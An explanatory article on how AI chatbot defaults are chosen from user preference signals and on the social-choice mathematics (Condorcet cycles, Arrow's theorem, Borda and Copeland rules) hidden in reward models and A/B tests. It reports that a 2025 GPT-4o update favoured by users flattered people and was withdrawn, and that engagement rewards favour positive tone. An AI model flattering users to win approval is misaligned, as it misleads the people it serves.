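# Whose satisfaction counts when AI models are chosen by aggregate user preference

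## How does user preference decide which model people get?

An AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from large amounts of text. Companies revise these models often, and each time they must choose which of several candidate versions becomes the default, the one users get unless they select another. Engineers can test some qualities directly, such as whether code runs. But there is no answer key for tone, length, tact, or how to reply to someone who is thinking of leaving a marriage, so companies measure what people like.

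That count is based on *preference signals*, which are any recorded signs that a user liked an answer or a model, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or a return visit the next day. A *rater* is a person whose judgement of an answer is recorded, whether a paid annotator, an ordinary user or a visitor voting on a public leaderboard. Preference signals play a part in a model update during training, in a trial on live users shortly before launch, and in public voting around the time of release.

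### Training against a reward model

After its initial training on text, a language model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers usually address this with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people's recorded judgements favour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the better one. Developers use those picks to train a *reward model*, a second program that gives each answer a single score, including answers that no human has rated. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that turns wins and losses into scores. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes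 high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues warn that when developers set this penalty low, even a small gap between two scores can move a lot of probability from one response to the other.

Companies usually combine several scores when training a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Somebody at the company decides how much each score counts, which shapes the resulting model.

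Preference data can come from ordinary users as well as annotators. When a user of Claude presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback to study user behaviour and train models. Meta has published a much fuller account of how such feedback can be used. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict the chance that a user of the Meta AI chatbot would attach a heart emoji to a reply. About 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the team built a dataset of one million replies and raised the share with hearts to 10% to give the model enough examples to learn from.

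They then trained versions of one Llama model that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. Every version had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, both built from annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

Han and colleagues chose hearts after checking several signals against retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. Users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. A similar rise in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations are modest. Hearts were also concentrated in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye.

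A company can also use a reward model of this kind to reject a candidate model before any user tries it. For ten earlier model versions, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta later saw among live users. Han and colleagues recommend screening models this way only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because their score mainly captures positive tone.

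### The A/B test before launch

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns users to a new model or the old one and compares the two groups' signals. Because users don't choose their model, a difference between the groups is evidence about the models rather than about the kind of person who seeks out a new one.

According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, the company tests a candidate model on users only after other reviews. Staff run the model through offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. In-house experts also talk with it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch; in early 2025 these dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, with further tests on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their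 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reconstructed how the company chose one update to GPT-4o, then the default model. Engineers made many versions, used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful, and ran A/B tests on those. One version stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version felt off, but user preference in effect outweighed their concern, and OpenAI launched it in April 2025. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

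OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to add an opt-in trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

In Meta's experiment, each version of the Llama model answered at least one million live prompts. The moderate version received hearts at a rate 9.7% higher than the baseline, and the aggressive version at a rate 28% higher. If the baseline was near the usual one heart per thousand replies, the 28% gain is about three extra hearts per ten thousand. The aggressive version also had the largest drop in helpfulness score.

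The same people trying the same models could easily produce a different winner depending on which measure is used. Meta measured hearts per reply, so a person who sends a hundred messages a day counts a hundred times as much as a person who sends one, whereas a return rate counts each person once. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an earlier design that compared average conversation length. Its developers split users at random between a plain chatbot and one that generated several replies and sent the highest-scoring one. Only systems that beat the previous best went on to a retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

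OpenAI has continued to use such signals in 2026, for smaller decisions as well as launches. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in January the company shortened two settings for how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works before it replies, "as we observed users prefer faster responses", and in February it shortened one again after testing. In March it wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

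Usage also decides which models disappear. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after what OpenAI (2026) calls "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying subscribers. In February 2026 it retired the model for good. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day by then, and that some of them protested. The company explained, as quoted by ITPro, that retiring models lets it improve "the models most people use today". It added that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

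### Public side-by-side voting

On LMArena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site combines all the votes from these self-selected raters into a single rating per model, on a scale similar to chess ratings.

Companies use the rating to publicize their models, which influences the choices of people outside the company. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, which announced that model, gives a leaderboard score of 1501 before the results on reasoning exams. VentureBeat noted that the score was preliminary and based on community votes cast before the release. Voters had therefore helped shape the model's reputation before the general public could try it.

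Companies also run side-by-side votes on their own sites. Users of Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, occasionally see two responses to one prompt and are asked to choose. Under its *Feedback* policy, Google keeps the conversation, both responses, the vote, any comments, and details such as which model wrote the answer and with what settings. A mode called Build Arena offers the same kind of comparison for whole applications that the models generate. Google says it uses this data to make decisions about models and features and to develop machine learning technology, so one vote may affect a model at more than one stage.

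### Choice, endorsement and benefit

The word "satisfaction" covers three things that can differ. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to quit her job and open a café. It gives her one enthusiastic answer, and another in which it works through the rent and concludes that the café will lose money. Her *choice* is the answer she prefers now, the enthusiastic one. A year later, with the lease signed and her savings gone, she may wish she had listened to the other answer. Her *endorsement* is what she would stand by later. *Benefit* is whether the answer did her good, in money, health or friendships, whatever she comes to think of it. The distinction hardly matters for a request like a spreadsheet formula, because the formula that works is also the one she picks and is glad of afterwards.

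Thumbs, hearts and side-by-side votes record what users choose, which may not be what they endorse or what benefits them. OpenAI acknowledged this gap after its April 2025 update, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) went further and defined success as users leaving with what they came for, rather than as time spent or clicks: "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." This definition is much closer to endorsement, and perhaps to benefit.

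It is also hard to measure. In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Sometimes it does, but people also return out of habit or loneliness. The return figures also matter commercially. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

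Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives some reason to doubt that usage is a good measure of benefit. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study with 981 people. OpenAI reports a correlation between extended daily use and worse outcomes, but unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more, so heavy use alone proves neither benefit nor harm. A/B tests report averages across the whole platform, and the MIT Media Lab notes that such averages may miss the effects of emotional use of ChatGPT, which is concentrated in a small group.

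### One default for a billion people

OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The figure may be too high because, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains, one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. In April 2025, when it put the number at 500 million, OpenAI acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference". Users can adjust the tone or pick a personality, but the company still has to choose the default. People differ in how much detail they want and in whether they want comfort or an argument, so any default favours some of them over others, whether or not the company intends it.

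Halpern and colleagues make the same point about reward models. The standard method treats disagreement among annotators as noise around a shared truth. If the annotators really want different things, fitting one score to their answers is a way of deciding between them. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, a *preference profile* is the full list of how each person in a group ranks the options, and an *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. No AI company has anything like a full profile of its users. Companies have scattered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and votes, which they combine using a rule they may never have explicitly written down.

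Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the choices that such a count conceals, including whom to ask. They start from the stakeholders, everyone a system will affect, and observe that developers have in practice recruited evaluators through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Live signals add users, but mainly those who press feedback buttons. Neither method includes a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot.

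Another is how to combine the answers. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could as well be three candidate models:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same voter rankings produce a different winner under each of three counting methods. If only first choices count, B wins with nine, against eight for A and six for C. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and passes its supporters' votes to their next choice, so A beats B by 12 to 11. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.

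One possible goal in choosing a model is *utilitarian welfare*, the average benefit across all people, counting how much each gains or loses. Votes are a poor guide to it because they record which model each person prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60 of 100 users find a new model slightly better, gaining 1 each on some common scale, while the other 40 lose 3 each because it no longer does what they relied on. The new model wins the vote by 60 to 40, but average benefit falls by 0.6.

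## Can many users' preferences between models be combined consistently?

Users' preferences can mostly be combined consistently when there are only two models. With three or more, a company can count every vote correctly and still find no stable answer to which model its users prefer. It can also end up with a default model that every user likes less than one it has already withdrawn.

### Two models

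In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It always produces a result, which may be a tie. It treats voters alike, so if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same. It treats the options alike, so if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too. Finally, if a model is tied or ahead and one more person switches to it, it wins.

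In the proof, only the number of votes for each model can matter, because voters count alike. If the numbers are equal, the result must be a tie, because the models are also treated alike. One more vote for the new model must then break the tie in its favour, and further votes for it cannot undo that. So the model with more votes wins.

A company that shows users two models side by side and launches the one most people choose is therefore using a sound voting method. In the usual A/B test, each user tries only one of the models. But suppose each user would give each model either a thumbs-up or nothing. Users who like both models, or neither, add the same amount on average to both groups' approval rates. The difference between the rates is then the share of users who like only the new model minus the share who like only the old one, so choosing the model with the higher rate amounts to a majority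 vote among the people for whom the change matters.

Companies often depart from May's conditions. Meta's count of hearts per reply gives heavy users more votes than light ones. A company that keeps the old model unless the new one wins by a clear margin favours the old model, though sparing people a pointless change is a decent reason to do so. Conitzer and colleagues question whether votes should count equally when some evaluators know far more than others, or when some merely follow others. Majority rule also ignores how strongly people feel.

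### Three models

Suppose a company has three candidates: A is brief, B is thorough and C is warm. Three users rank them as follows.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Users 1 and 3 prefer model A to B, users 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and users 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so every model loses to another by two votes to one. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. There is no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. The 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example also produce a cycle, preferring A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8.

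In a cycle, the order of the votes decides the result. If the company tests A against B and then the winner against C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B against C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with A against C, it ends up with B. The model that enters last wins every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls this path dependence. In a company, the order may depend only on which team finishes first.

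### A chain of A/B tests

With four models, something worse can happen. Suppose x is the current default, and three users have these rankings:

| User | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| V1 | x, y, b, a |
| V2 | a, x, y, b |
| V3 | b, a, x, y |

The company tests a against x. V2 and V3 prefer a, so a becomes the default. Later it tests b, which V1 and V3 prefer to a, so b becomes the default. Then it tests y, which V1 and V2 prefer to b. After three releases, each backed by two-thirds of users, the default is y, even though all three users prefer x to y.

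Nehring, Pivato and Puppe give this example, with other letters, in *Unanimity Overruled* (2013) and trace it to a 1988 book by the economist Hervé Moulin. The example needs at least four options. In a shorter chain, from x to a to y, the two majorities must share at least one voter, who prefers y to a and a to x, and therefore y to x. Three majorities need not have any voter in common, as in the example, where V1 loses the first vote, V2 the second and V3 the third.

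By the same reasoning, for any series of tests to leave everyone worse off, every user must have been on the losing side at least once, so the losing shares must add up to at least 100%. If the new model wins each test by 55 to 45, this could happen in three steps. If the company insisted on majorities of 80%, it would take at least five.

This example shows what the procedure permits and does not describe any company's actual releases. It also assumes that users choose directly between two models. If a company instead compares the share of users who give each model a thumbs-up, each model gets a single score, and the scores cannot form a cycle as long as the users and their standards stay the same. Anyone in the example who was satisfied with y would also be satisfied with x, so y could not score higher. But standards may shift. People who judge a model against the one they used last week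 are making something close to a direct comparison, even if they rate only the new one. OpenAI collects both side-by-side choices and ratings, so the danger applies to it, but probably less than the example suggests.

Keeping older models in the tests is an easy precaution. A single comparison of y with x would have favored x by three votes to none.

Voters who knew the whole sequence in advance could also protect themselves. In *Sequential pairwise voting*, Osborne (2025) studies people who vote with later rounds in mind. If each vote eliminates an option, they never choose a result that they all like less than some other option. In the example, V3 likes b best but would vote for a in the second test, because b would later lose to y. Then a would survive to the end. Chatbot users can't do this because they don't know which models are coming.

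### How often do cycles occur?

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) examined seven sets of human votes on AI models, covering text, search, image understanding, and the generation of images and video. Four of the seven contained a majority cycle. In the image-understanding set, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model in that set head to head, which made it the Condorcet winner. All seven sets had such a winner, so the cycles involved models that a company looking for the best one would have discarded anyway.

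Some of these cycles may be accidents of sampling. One, among eight image generators, consists of wins with 51%, 52% and 52% of the vote, and a few more votes could reverse any of them. The top model in that set won at least 60% of the vote against every rival. The Condorcet winners in four of the sets also need to be read with caution, because those sets include only models with published prices. Each winner is therefore the best of a short list, in one case just five models.

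Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether one score per model could account for votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, once sampling noise was considered. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A beats C 69% of the time. If the real figure is different, no set of scores fits exactly, even when there is no majority cycle. Xing kept 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and found that 4.2% of the variation in the results was inconsistent in this way. In simulated votes, where each model really had a single score, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average. It would produce a share as high as 4.2% less than 1% of the time, so the inconsistency is very likely real, though small.

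The source of this inconsistency is less clear. The data combine votes from many people on many prompts, and pooling alone can produce cycles. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the Arena data do not identify voters and that one person may have voted several times. It is therefore impossible to tell from such data whether people with steady rankings disagree with each other or whether the same person wants different things from one prompt to the next. Xing's explanation is that raters have limited attention, so they easily notice some differences between answers and miss others. The estimated inconsistency was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to judge, which fits that explanation but does not establish it.

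In theory, cycles should be much more common. If three people each rank three options at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in one case in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the number of options grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain and the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero. The proof assumes that each person's ranking is drawn at random, with limits on how much likelier some rankings can be than others. That assumption seems to fit poorly when people compare a strong model with a weak one, because most of them agree, but better when they choose among hundreds of similar poems.

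A cycle at the top therefore looks uncommon when the models differ a lot in quality, as they do on a public leaderboard. The versions in a company's final A/B test are usually much closer in quality, so the Arena results may understate how common such cycles are there.

Cycles are also easy to find when models are compared by measurements instead of people's votes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used test results from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters ranking the models. In 51 of the subjects, at least one combination of three measures produced a cycle. This count is generous, since a single cycle is enough to include a subject. Still, a company that picks models by how many measures they win on should expect to meet this problem.

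### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority is only one way to count. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one could do better. Applied to AI models, his conditions are:

- The rule works whatever the users' rankings turn out to be. Even three users and three models allow 2,197 combinations, counting ties.
- The result is always a ranking of the models, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
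- If every user prefers one model to another, the preferred model ranks higher.
- There is no dictator, meaning a user whose preferences the ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.
- The order of any two models depends only on how users rank those two against each other. This condition is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority meets every condition except the second. The Borda rule, the points method under which C won among Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, fails the last one. If the four people who rank the options C, A, B switch to C, B, A, nobody has changed how they rank B against C. But B gains four points, so it beats C by 28 to 25 instead of losing by 24 to 25.

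One standard proof uses a Condorcet cycle. A group of users is decisive if the collective ranking follows them whenever they all agree. By the third condition, all the users together are decisive. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts. The first part ranks three models x, y, z, the second ranks them y, z, x, and everyone else ranks them z, x, y. Both parts put y above z, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts x above z, it agrees with the first part against everyone else. If it does not, it must put y above x, which agrees with the second part against everyone else. The third and fifth conditions together imply that a group that prevails against everyone else on one pair of models does so on every pair, so one of the two parts is decisive on its own. Repeating the split on each new decisive part eventually leaves a single decisive user.

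The theorem shows that no procedure for working out "what users prefer" from their rankings works in every possible case. It doesn't show that any given rule fails often. The problem remains even if a company needs only a winner and not a full ranking, because, as Conitzer and colleagues note, a similar theorem covers rules that pick just one option. Some political theorists, following William Riker, have concluded that the will of the people is an illusion. Others reply that nobody should demand all five conditions at once. The second view is more useful for choosing a model, because the company has to give up one of the conditions and can choose which.

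### How choosing a model differs from an election

Arrow considered a fixed list of options and a fixed group of people who can each rank all of them. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare this setting with how developers collect human feedback and find that hardly any of it applies directly.

Each rater compares only a few options. The 32 models in Xing's analysis make 496 possible pairs, but only 74 had the 100 clear votes that the analysis required. For the other pairs, a ranking has to rely on shared opponents, inferring that A is probably better than C because A beat B and B beat C. This inference fails when preferences form a cycle, with C beating A, and with sparse data the analyst may never collect the votes that would reveal the cycle.

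Raters are also only a sample of users. One vote can decide an election, but a one-vote win in a model test is almost no evidence of what the millions of users who did not take part prefer. Dai and Fleisig adapt the classical conditions to allow for this. For example, their version of unanimity applies only when everyone prefers one answer by more than a minimum amount, and it must also hold for people and answers outside the data.

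The largest difference is that a reward model must also score answers that nobody has seen. A rater who compares two replies about a soup recipe has not judged how either model would handle a tenancy dispute. Dai and Fleisig treat every combination of a prompt and a response as a separate option, so the reward model must score infinitely many options. It is as if an election had to determine how good any future candidate would be, as well as who won. Halpern and colleagues add that even when a reward model combines people's judgements well, a language model trained with it can still fail to reflect them, because training changes what the language model writes. A choice between finished models is closer to an ordinary election because there are few candidates, but users still have to choose between them without seeing how each would answer questions they have yet to ask.

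The company also decides which candidate models exist, how many of them are near-copies of each other, and in what order they are compared with the default. In elections, people with a stake in the outcome usually don't have those powers.

A company can offer more than one model, which makes conflicting preferences easier to handle. As Conitzer and colleagues observe, a country can have only one president, but friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up.

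### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible set of rankings. Suppose that the models differ only in answer length, and that each user has an ideal length and likes a model less the further it is from that ideal. Social choice theorists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed that pairwise majority then produces no cycles, and that the favourite of the median user, whose ideal length is in the middle, beats every other model. The three users who produced the cycle above cannot all have single-peaked preferences, because whichever model is in the middle by length, one of them ranks it last, and a user with single-peaked preferences would never do that.

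This works when models differ on a single dimension, such as length or warmth. It no longer holds with two or more dimensions, and most new models differ from the old one in tone, accuracy, speed and caution at once. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that unless opinions balance in a very special way, some series of majority votes can lead from any position to any other. Agreement about what counts as good can still help prevent such cycles. Gharat and colleagues found no majority cycles in their sets for search and for recent text models, and they suggest that clearer standards of quality made those votes more orderly than votes on pictures.

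Another option is to weaken one of the other conditions, most obviously independence. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives a milder version that the Borda rule satisfies, in which the choice between two models may also depend on how many other models each user ranks between them. A different method, ranked pairs, starts from the majority votes and ignores the narrowest one that completes a cycle. For Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, this drops A's 12-to-11 win over B and leaves the order B, C, A. A company could also choose at random among the models in a cycle, as the method of maximal lotteries does with carefully chosen weights.

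A worse option is to loosen the requirement of a consistent ranking, so that A can tie with B and B with C while A still ranks above C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, this permits only oligarchies, in which each member of some fixed group can block any result they oppose.

The third way to avoid the problem is to collect more than rankings. Arrow deliberately allowed only the order in which people place the options, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. If a company knew how much each user gains or loses from each model, it could add up the amounts and choose the model with the highest total. Ranking models by their totals never produces a cycle, and it would protect a minority with a great deal at stake.

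Adding up users' gains and losses requires a common unit, which is hard to find. In the earlier example, 60 users gain 1 each and 40 lose 3 each, so the company should keep the old model. Measuring the 40 users' losses in units three times as large makes each loss 1 and the total a gain of 20, so the company should switch. The change of unit doesn't affect what any user would choose, even between gambles, so observing their choices can't show which unit is right. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include strength of preference and showed how much depends on what one assumes about comparing that strength between people.

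Vote shares do not show how much better one model is than another. A model may win 90% of comparisons because nearly everyone likes it very slightly more. Xing points out that an even split could mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters failed to notice.

People who are asked for scores can exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators give a response 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third evaluator reports 3, the average is 5. Reporting 0 instead lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the score they wanted. The median would prevent this, since it is 6 either way, but it also discards most of the information about strength of preference that the scores were meant to provide.

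Rough comparisons are still possible without an exact unit. If an update stops a blind user's screen reader from working with the chatbot, that plainly matters more than another user's mild taste for shorter paragraphs. Companies also make such comparisons implicitly whenever they choose a measure. If a company aims to raise average benefit and counts each user once, it assumes that everyone cares equally. If it counts subscription revenue instead, it assumes that people care in proportion to what they pay, which gives a lawyer on an expensive plan more weight than a student on the free one.

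## Which voting rule is hidden in reward models and ratings?

The usual method of fitting a reward model to people's choices implicitly applies a voting rule. Given enough data, it ranks answers as the Borda rule does, by their average share of wins against the other answers. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. The Borda rule can put the majority's favourite second, and its result depends on which other answers the developers included.

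If every user rated every model once, ranking models by their share of thumbs-up ratings would be approval voting, in which people endorse as many options as they like and the option with the most endorsements wins. Pairwise comparisons are harder to add up because each vote covers only two options.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. If r(a) is the score of option a, then

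P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the model in 1929 as a way to rank players in a tournament, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Public leaderboards such as LMArena fit the same kind of model to whole AI systems instead of single answers.

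To find the scores, developers minimise a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the votes. Each vote adds

log(1 + exp(−(winner's score − loser's score)))

to the total. A vote for an option that leads by 1 adds 0.31, and a vote for an option that trails by 1 adds 1.31. If a wins 60 of 100 votes against b and there are no other options, the loss is smallest when a leads by 0.41, which is the gap at which the formula gives a 60% chance.

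The formula makes sense if all raters share one scale of quality and differ only by noise, so that picking the worse option is a mistake that becomes more likely when the two options are close in quality. That is a reasonable assumption when people judge which of two summaries is more accurate, but it fits badly when they choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one. Answers A and B would get the same 60–40 split whether every rater picks A 60% of the time or 60% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

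*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. In one imagined example, a chatbot gives college admissions advice to users who mostly come from richer families. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. The reward model has no information about users' incomes, so it gives lower scores to answers that mention the grant, even when a poor student asks. Instructions to raters can also be hidden context. In one Anthropic dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful answer in others, and a reward model trained on both merges the two standards into one score.

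### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Under the Borda count, an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Dividing its total by the maximum possible gives its average win rate against the other options.

Halpern and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores produce the same ranking in an idealised case where the developers know exactly how the population splits on every pair and the reward model can give each option any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

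The proof starts by raising one option's score slightly. The loss changes at a rate equal to the wins the formula predicts for that option minus its actual wins, summed over its opponents. Raising the score therefore improves the fit if the option wins more often than predicted, and lowering it improves the fit if the option wins less often. At the best fit, neither change helps, so every option's predicted average share of wins must equal its actual average share.

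The other step is to compare two options against the same set of opponents, which is possible if each option also counts as tying with itself. The option with the higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted average is higher. Since predicted and actual averages are equal, its actual average is higher too. Sorting options by score therefore gives the same order as sorting them by average share of wins.

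The first step is already in Zermelo's work. In 2009 Anderson and three co-authors proved the match with the Borda rule for voters who rank every option, and Siththaranjan and colleagues extended it to RLHF, including the small penalty that developers often place on very large scores. Without a penalty there may be no best fit, because raising the score of an option that never loses keeps lowering the loss. A best fit with finite scores still exists if, however the options are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) checked this condition in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, using CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people rank four answers to each prompt. The condition held for 1,320 of the dataset's 1,399 sets of rankings.

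### A majority favourite in second place

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them as b, c, a. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

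Answer a is the first choice of a majority and beats both b and c by 60 to 40. Answer b still wins under the Borda rule because everyone prefers it to c.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives scores of 0 for a, about 0.31 for b and about −1.24 for c. These scores predict that b would beat a 58% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer a. They also predict that a would beat c 78% of the time and b would beat c 82% of the time, while the real figures are 60% and 100%. The errors cancel out for each answer, so its predicted average win rate is exactly right.

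If the developers remove c, a beats b. Nobody prefers c to b, yet c's presence determines which of the other two comes first. This is the Borda rule's failure of independence again, and it matters in practice because developers of reward models choose where the answers come from. The result also depends on how often c appears. If more than a fifth of the answers in the comparisons are c, b gets the top score, and if fewer are, a does. Adding a batch of poor drafts to the comparisons can therefore change which good answer the reward model scores highest, even though no rater has changed their mind.

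Raters can exploit this too. If more than a third of a's supporters claim to prefer c to b, b's average falls below 0.6 and a comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters with different preferences can generally have a reason to misreport them. A rater who sees a handful of random pairs would find it hard to plan this, but an organised group might manage it.

### The case for the compromise

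Some people think the Borda rule gets this example right. Answer b is nobody's last choice, while a is the last choice of 40%. If each step up a ranking is worth the same to everyone, b also gives more benefit on average, because its average position is 1.4 steps above the bottom, compared with 1.2 for a. On this view c is relevant because the 40% place it between b and a, which is some evidence that they strongly dislike a, whereas the 60% place nothing between a and b.

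Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring widely acceptable options over strongly supported ones, and as penalising divisive options. That seems sensible for a default model that has to serve everyone. If a question touches on religion, an answer that nearly all users find fair is probably a better default than one that 60% love and 40% find insulting.

The usual criticism is that the same trait rewards blandness. A reward model of this kind would tend to prefer a poem that everyone finds pleasant to one that many readers find wonderful and others can't stand. The argument from average benefit also assumes equal steps between ranks. In the example, b is better on average only if the 40% care more than one and a half times as much about the difference between a and b as the 60% do. Their rankings are weak evidence about that, and c may be closer to b or to a than its place in the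 middle suggests. Social choice theorists use *distortion* to measure how much benefit a rule can lose, in the worst case, because rankings don't show how strong preferences are.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers sometimes collect several votes on the same pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems do this and treat the minority's votes as noise. With those votes discarded, the fitted scores follow a different voting rule, the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The proof is the same as before, except that every contest now counts as 100 to 0, so an option's average share of wins is its number of majority wins divided by its number of opponents.

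In the example, a has two majority wins, b has one and c has none, so the Copeland rule ranks a first. The rule always puts a Condorcet winner at the top, but it ignores the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. It also produces ties, as in the cycle among Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, where each option beats exactly one other.

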